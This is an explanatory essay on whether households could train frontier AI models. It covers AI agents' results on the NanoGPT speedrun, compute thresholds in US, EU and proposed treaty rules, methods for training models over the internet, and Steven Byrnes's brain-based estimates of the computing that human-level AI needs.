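Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that Fable 5 took 8.7 days and 811 experiments. Renting the eight chips it used for that long would cost a hobbyist roughly $5,000, not including the cost of Fable 5 itself.

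Almost all the models proposed similar ideas but differed in how they tested them. Weaker models rejected ideas after a single unlucky run or because of bugs in their own code. Grok 4.5 rejected a useful technique twice because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried discarded ideas after other parts of the program had changed. When Fable 5 could find no more single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that improved results only when combined. This is close to what an experienced researcher does, and it suggests that agents could already help an amateur with much of the routine work.

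METR (2026) estimates that people pay about $2,500 in labour for each further 1% improvement in the speedrun. Fable 5 cut the number of steps by 17%, which would be worth more than $40,000 at that rate. This comparison overstates the agent's achievement, because the first improvements to an ordinary program are much easier than the later ones whose cost METR estimated. Fable 5 had also probably seen many of the methods during its own training, and none of the 153 attempts produced a fundamentally new one.

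Large runs differ from the speedrun, whose small model trains in minutes, so an agent can try hundreds of variations in a week. Prime Intellect doubts that the tricks its agents found would carry over to real training, and *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, which summarises METR's earlier analysis, points out that pretraining is only one part of developing a model. The speedrun also doesn't involve the problems of a long run, such as keeping many chips working together or finding a fault in the data three weeks in.

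More skill would also not make up for missing hardware. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering work at leading laboratories 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because researchers still had to wait for computing to run their experiments. A household would face the same limit with far fewer chips. But reproducing published work takes less research, and agents will probably remove the skill barrier to that well before households have the hardware.

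### What the rules allow

Rules on AI training in the US and the European Union apply according to the number of operations in a training run, and the current thresholds are higher than ten gaming cards can reach in a year. No law in either place requires a person to register or limit a home computer because it could train AI. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

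| Rule or proposal | Threshold, in operations | Time for ten RTX 5090s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed treaty from MIRI researchers: monitoring | 10²² | 2.5 months |
| EU guidelines on which models count as general-purpose | 10²³ | 2 years |
| MIRI treaty: ban | 10²⁴ | 21 years |
| EU AI Act: extra duties for the most capable models | 10²⁵ | 210 years |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 2,100 years |

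The EU duties also apply only to people who release a model, and California's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Chinese households do face a hardware restriction, because American export controls keep the full RTX 5090 out of China. Nvidia designed a slower version to sell there.

Companies themselves now say the thresholds are too high. Anthropic treated 10²⁶ operations as a starting point when it backed SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish argues that a rule based only on 10²⁶ misses some powerful models, and that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, IT之家 reports. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss and cross each one only when they can monitor their models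 well enough (Kaplan), though such an agreement would not bind a hobbyist.

The MIRI researchers' proposal, from November 2025, comes closest to regulating home computers. Besides limiting training runs, it would require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips to keep them in a monitored facility. Ten RTX 5090s have about as much computing power as four H100s, so it would take about 38 to reach the limit. The aim is to stop secret projects from training dangerous models on unmonitored chips.

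A scheme that monitors all large groups of chips can let researchers publish better methods freely, because only the monitored groups are big enough to use them. Cheap frontier runs undermine that approach. BackslashN thinks Anthropic's figures are bad news for one such proposal, Plan A, since unmonitored chips may soon be enough for a frontier run, if they are not already. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

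Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need. Nesov estimates that the training methods of 2026 are about three times as efficient as those used for Fable 5, so matching Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ operations. That would require more than 30,000 H100s running for three months. No household could do this, and a country would find it hard to hide.

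How long this protection lasts can be calculated the same way as the household's wait. Sixteen H100s running for a year do about 2 × 10²³ operations, about 500 times too few. Faster chips do not help a secret project because the limit counts performance, so only better methods can close the gap. That would take about 5.7 years if methods improved threefold a year, 3.5 years at sixfold and 1.5 years at 60-fold. A treaty could lower the limit in response, but halving it three times would bring it down to about five of today's top gaming cards. The treaty could also restrict research into better methods, as the MIRI proposal does.

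Governments would find a limit on gaming cards harder to enforce than one on data centres. They could control new sales, since very few companies make the chips, but Nvidia has already sold millions of powerful cards to gamers. A house that draws 6 kilowatts day and night looks unusual to an electricity company, but the cause could be a heated swimming pool. For the next few years, the amount of computation needed will restrain households far more than any rule.

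## Could pooled home computers or a brain-like algorithm close the gap?

Ten top gaming cards would need about 2,100 years to do 10²⁶ operations. Households could get around this by sharing the work with thousands of others over the internet, or by using a learning algorithm that needs far less arithmetic. Several groups have already trained language models over the internet, though mostly on data-centre chips. Such an algorithm is still hypothetical, but Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has argued in detail that one exists, using the human brain as evidence.

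### Why training normally needs fast links

Engineers usually split up a training run by giving every machine a full copy of the model. Each machine reads a different batch of text and calculates adjustments to the parameters. The machines then average these adjustments to keep the copies identical, and move on to the next batch. In a data centre this happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* estimates that internet connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower than the links inside a data centre.

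The time each update takes is roughly

2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ connection speed,

where the 2 covers sending and receiving. A typical home connection uploads about 60 million bits a second. At that speed, one update of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take eight days. Its training needed about 235,000 updates, so Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the total at 5,000 years.

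In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method in which machines share updates much less often. Each machine trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the machines average their results. Updating once every 500 steps cut the traffic 500-fold and made the model only slightly worse. The loss in quality grows with the number of machines because the separately trained copies drift apart. With eight machines instead of one, about a third of the computing is wasted. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 machines would need six times as many operations as a data centre to produce an equally good model.

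Sending less data in each update also helps. SparseLoCo, the method that *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes, divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Every change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block. An ordinary update uses 32 bits for every parameter, so the saving is

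(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146.

The machines also train for 30 steps between updates, which brings the total reduction in data sent to about 4,400-fold. Each machine keeps a record of the changes it did not send and adds them to the next round, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent.

### The runs so far

The size of a training run follows from a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

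The table applies it to three models trained over the internet and one that Meta trained in the normal way. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) gave all four the same tests in *Covenant-72B*. The last column shows their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Operations | Who supplied the computing | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
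| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | approved participants, with up to 112 H100s | 32.7% |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 3 × 10²³ | approved participants | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 5 × 10²³ | anyone with at least eight B200s | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta, 2023) | 70 billion | 8 × 10²³ | Meta | 65.6% |

Consilience did no better than guessing, but its score comes from a copy saved while the project was still under way. Covenant-72B is the best evidence that training over the internet can produce a reasonable model. After training on about half as much text as Llama 2 70B, it beat that model on two of seven tests and lost the other five, mostly by small margins. The methods have clearly improved. INTELLECT-1's machines stopped for about 8 minutes to exchange updates after every 38 minutes of work, whereas Covenant-72B's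 stopped for 70 seconds after every 20 minutes, although the model was seven times larger. But Covenant-72B still only roughly matched a model Meta had released nearly three years earlier.

Covenant AI let strangers join, so it had to guard against people who sent useless or harmful updates. A program called a validator tested a sample of the updates by measuring how much each one reduced the model's loss. It also checked whether an update helped more on the text the participant was assigned than on other text. If it did not, the participant lost points, because they had probably copied someone else's work. High scorers earned rewards through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network.

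At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of about 17 per update. Each used a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which costs several hundred thousand dollars, so these were not ordinary households. Gaming cards could not easily have replaced the B200s, because every participant had to hold the full model in memory. By the 12-byte rule, that takes about 860 gigabytes during training, as much memory as 27 top gaming cards have.

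Pluralis, a company that develops training over the internet, is working on a method that suits small machines better. Each machine holds only a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the machine with the next ones. If a model's layers become twice as wide, the data passing between machines doubles but the arithmetic quadruples, so machines training larger models spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data. Pluralis has also found a way to shrink the data up to 100-fold. It has trained a model with 8 billion parameters using this method and one with 7.5 billion through a network of volunteers, both small by 2026 standards.

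Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many machines. In 2025 Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2, starting from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Most of them generated attempts at practice tasks, which a machine can do alone, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Generating attempts took about four times as much computing as updating the model. Home computers could probably do this kind of work, but INTELLECT-2 still depended on a model that a large company had already trained. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in the conventional, centralised way.

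### How far pooling could go

Training Covenant-72B took about one two-hundredth of 10²⁶ operations. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet were about a thousandth the size of the largest frontier runs. Runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. But recent growth looks slower. Operations rose about eightfold between INTELLECT-1 at the end of 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, or nearly fivefold a year, which is no faster than the frontier.

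Epoch AI thinks the methods could already handle much larger runs, and that the harder task is finding enough computers. It compares two earlier networks:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. In 100 days that would add up to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to GPT-4's training run.
- Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips would be enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

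Based on these examples, Epoch AI estimates that the largest networks of 2025 could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 and, with longer training, do runs 50 to 5,000 times as large. It suggests that the fast growth could last three to six years, although at a full 20-fold a year, runs would reach those limits in about one to three. Either way, it does not expect runs over the internet to reach the frontier this decade.

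Many ordinary computer owners joined Folding@home, which gives each computer a separate piece of work. Bitcoin pays its participants, and companies with warehouses of specialised machines have largely displaced the hobbyists who started it. Covenant AI also paid its participants, who had data-centre chips. A network that paid enough to reach Bitcoin's size would therefore probably consist mostly of businesses.

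In principle, 21,000 well-tuned RTX 5090s in home computers could do 10²⁶ operations in a year. If the waste from machines training separately keeps growing at the rate seen with eight machines, the job would take about 230,000 cards. Their electricity would cost around $200 million a year, about the same as renting enough data-centre chips to do the same work. The participants would also need cards worth more than $1 billion, though many gamers already own one.

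That makes volunteer training unattractive to anyone who just wants a good model cheaply. It could still appeal to people who have idle cards or want a model that no company will make. But participants all get the same model, and the organisers decide what it learns, whereas each customer on a shared chip run gets their own design.

Large companies can use the same methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from companies that spread one run across several of their own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. Like better algorithms, lower communication requirements help the leaders as well as everyone else.

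A training run of 10²⁵ operations over the internet would make pooling home computers look much more promising, particularly if most participants had only one or two gaming cards. If the largest pooled runs keep growing no faster than frontier runs, or still require data-centre servers, pooling will remain a way for small companies to compete with bigger ones.

### One human lifetime of learning

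Byrnes argues that present AI models are an inefficient way to produce intelligence, and that the human brain shows a much better one. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes estimates the hardware needed to run a program that could do science as well as John von Neumann, a few years after researchers discover how to build it. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC from early 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 card, could run it at human speed.

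The estimate starts with the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each one carries an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated in a report that a computer would need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal. Byrnes thinks one is enough, which puts the brain at no more than 10¹⁴ operations a second, about as many as an RTX 4090 can do.

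Byrnes considers even this figure too high, because a programmer who understood the brain's method would not need to imitate every cell. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but would take far longer if it simulated every transistor in a pocket calculator. Similarly, about 30 nerve cells may together produce a regular rhythm that a program could generate with one line of code. Byrnes guesses that using the brain's method without imitating its cells could reduce the computing needed 100-fold, but gives no derivation.

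Byrnes next estimates how much the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can store. GPT-3 would fit into about 100 gigabytes, and Byrnes guesses that it knows 100 times as many facts as a person does, so a person's share would take about one gigabyte. Byrnes supposes that this sort of knowledge takes up about a tenth of the cortex. The whole cortex would then hold about ten gigabytes, which fits on a gaming card. In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, which would take four RTX 5090s to hold, after considering Kim Peek, an American who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes left the 75% estimate unchanged, partly because a person uses only a small part of their memory at any moment.

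These figures cover running the program, not training it. In *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, Carlsmith points out that training turns computing and data into software that nobody knows how to write directly. Byrnes estimates the training cost from how long people take to learn. Raising a child to be a competent 20-year-old engineer uses about 20 times as much brain activity as that engineer's next year of work. For language models, the equivalent ratio may be several hundred million. If the human ratio applies, a person who can afford to run such a program can also afford to train it.

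Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁴ operations a second, a lifetime of learning takes about 10²³ operations. An RTX 5090 would need nearly 80 years to do this if badly tuned, at 40 trillion operations a second, or about 21 years if well tuned, at 150 trillion. The slower speed is probably more realistic at first, because Nvidia designed the card's fastest units for the arithmetic that current AI models use.

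| Assumption about the brain | Operations for the learning | One slow card | One well-tuned card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² a second, 15 years of learning | 5 × 10²⁰ | 5 months | 6 weeks |
| 10¹² a second, 30 years | 10²¹ | 10 months | 11 weeks |
| 10¹⁴ a second, 30 years | 10²³ | 79 years | 21 years |
| 10¹⁵ a second, 30 years | 10²⁴ | 790 years | 210 years |
| 10¹⁷ a second, 30 years | 10²⁶ | 79,000 years | 21,000 years |

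Home training within a year therefore depends on the 100-fold saving or another equally large one. Starting from 10¹⁴, ten well-tuned cards would still need two years. Byrnes suggests cutting the learning period to 15 years, because the cleverest 15-year-olds can program better than most adults, but that only halves the time. On the highest estimate, one lifetime takes 10²⁶ operations, the same as a large language model's training run in 2026, so a brain-like algorithm would not help the household.

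### Has nobody looked hard enough?

Ajeya Cotra, also then at Open Philanthropy, gave a similar idea only 5% weight in a 2020 forecast. Cotra estimated that a lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, then multiplied by 1,000 because human inventions tend to be much less efficient than their natural equivalents. Cotra also thought that if the idea were right, someone should already have succeeded. DeepMind had used 10²³ operations to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, and richer projects could have afforded much more.

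Byrnes answers both points in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*. Byrnes argues that the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice, because a computer that simulated the brain would already use about 10,000 times as much power as the brain does, and that no company, however rich, could have run an algorithm that nobody had invented. Byrnes accepts that simple, valuable ideas rarely stay undiscovered for long, but cites wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. Byrnes's main evidence is the brain, which does things that neuroscientists cannot yet reproduce in a working program.

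If such an algorithm exists, a large AI company might find it first, but Byrnes argues that a university group or start-up could do so instead, because researchers run far more experiments on small computers than on giant ones. AlexNet is a precedent, and Barnett's finding that about half of 36 important AI innovations needed no more than eight H100s also supports this. Byrnes expects language models to remain research tools, like search engines, rather than make such a discovery themselves. AI agents' records in the NanoGPT speedrun make that harder to believe, although the agents didn't invent a fundamentally new method.

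Large laboratories could use a brain-like algorithm on a much bigger scale, whoever found it. At $3 an hour for an H100, 10²³ operations would cost about $200,000. A laboratory with 25,000 H100s could do them in under three hours if the work divided perfectly among the chips, though learning that has to happen in sequence would take longer. The frontier gap might therefore stay large even if the lag for human-level AI fell to almost nothing. Byrnes accepts that bigger systems would be more capable, but worries about how much harm a small one could do. Toner's fixed-capability targets reflect the same concern.

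### Do brains translate into graphics cards?

A synapse stores information and calculates with it in the same place. A graphics card has to fetch its data from memory first, and an RTX 4090 can do about 100 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. If every synapse needed its own byte for every signal, a brain-like program would need around 100 cards to run at human speed. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who has debated this with Byrnes, thinks training would take about 1,000 cards, mainly because of memory.

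Cannell also argues that graphics cards are fast only at multiplying full tables of numbers, whereas a table of the brain's connections would be mostly zeros, because most pairs of nerve cells are not connected. The card would spend most of its time multiplying by zero, which raises the requirement to about 10¹⁷ operations a second. Other critics reach a similar figure because slow chemical processes inside each cell seem to affect learning, and a computer might have to imitate them.

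Byrnes replies that the brain probably uses many synapses to store each piece of information because it needs that information in many calculations at once, whereas a computer could store it once and reuse it. Byrnes also compares the brain's language areas with GPT-3 to argue that brains do not accomplish unusually much with each operation. If these areas do a tenth of the brain's 10¹⁴ operations a second and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, each thought uses about 3 × 10¹² operations. GPT-3 uses about a tenth as many to process one token and learn from it.

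That comparison is weak because nobody knows whether one step of GPT-3 accomplishes as much as one human thought. Cannell's objection is also uncertain, because it assumes a good program would copy the brain's wiring fairly closely. Byrnes lists a related worry as the most likely way to be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. Researchers might miss an important principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with more computing, as they arguably do now.

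The clearest evidence for Byrnes's argument would be a small program that learned fluent language and sound reasoning, even if it knew few facts, on one card and from about as many words as a person encounters by early adulthood. A person has heard and read perhaps a few hundred million words by then, whereas the FineWeb collection contains 15 trillion tokens. Better measurements of the brain's memory would also help test the argument, because a capacity of tens of terabytes would rule out a single card.

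Progress with present methods weakens the case that human-level AI needs a different algorithm, though a cheaper one could still exist. Byrnes does not expect a language model ever to build a billion-dollar company without human help, so one that did would be evidence against his view. Thousands of companies and universities can already afford a $200,000 training run, so each year that none of them finds the missing idea makes it a little less likely that the idea is simple.
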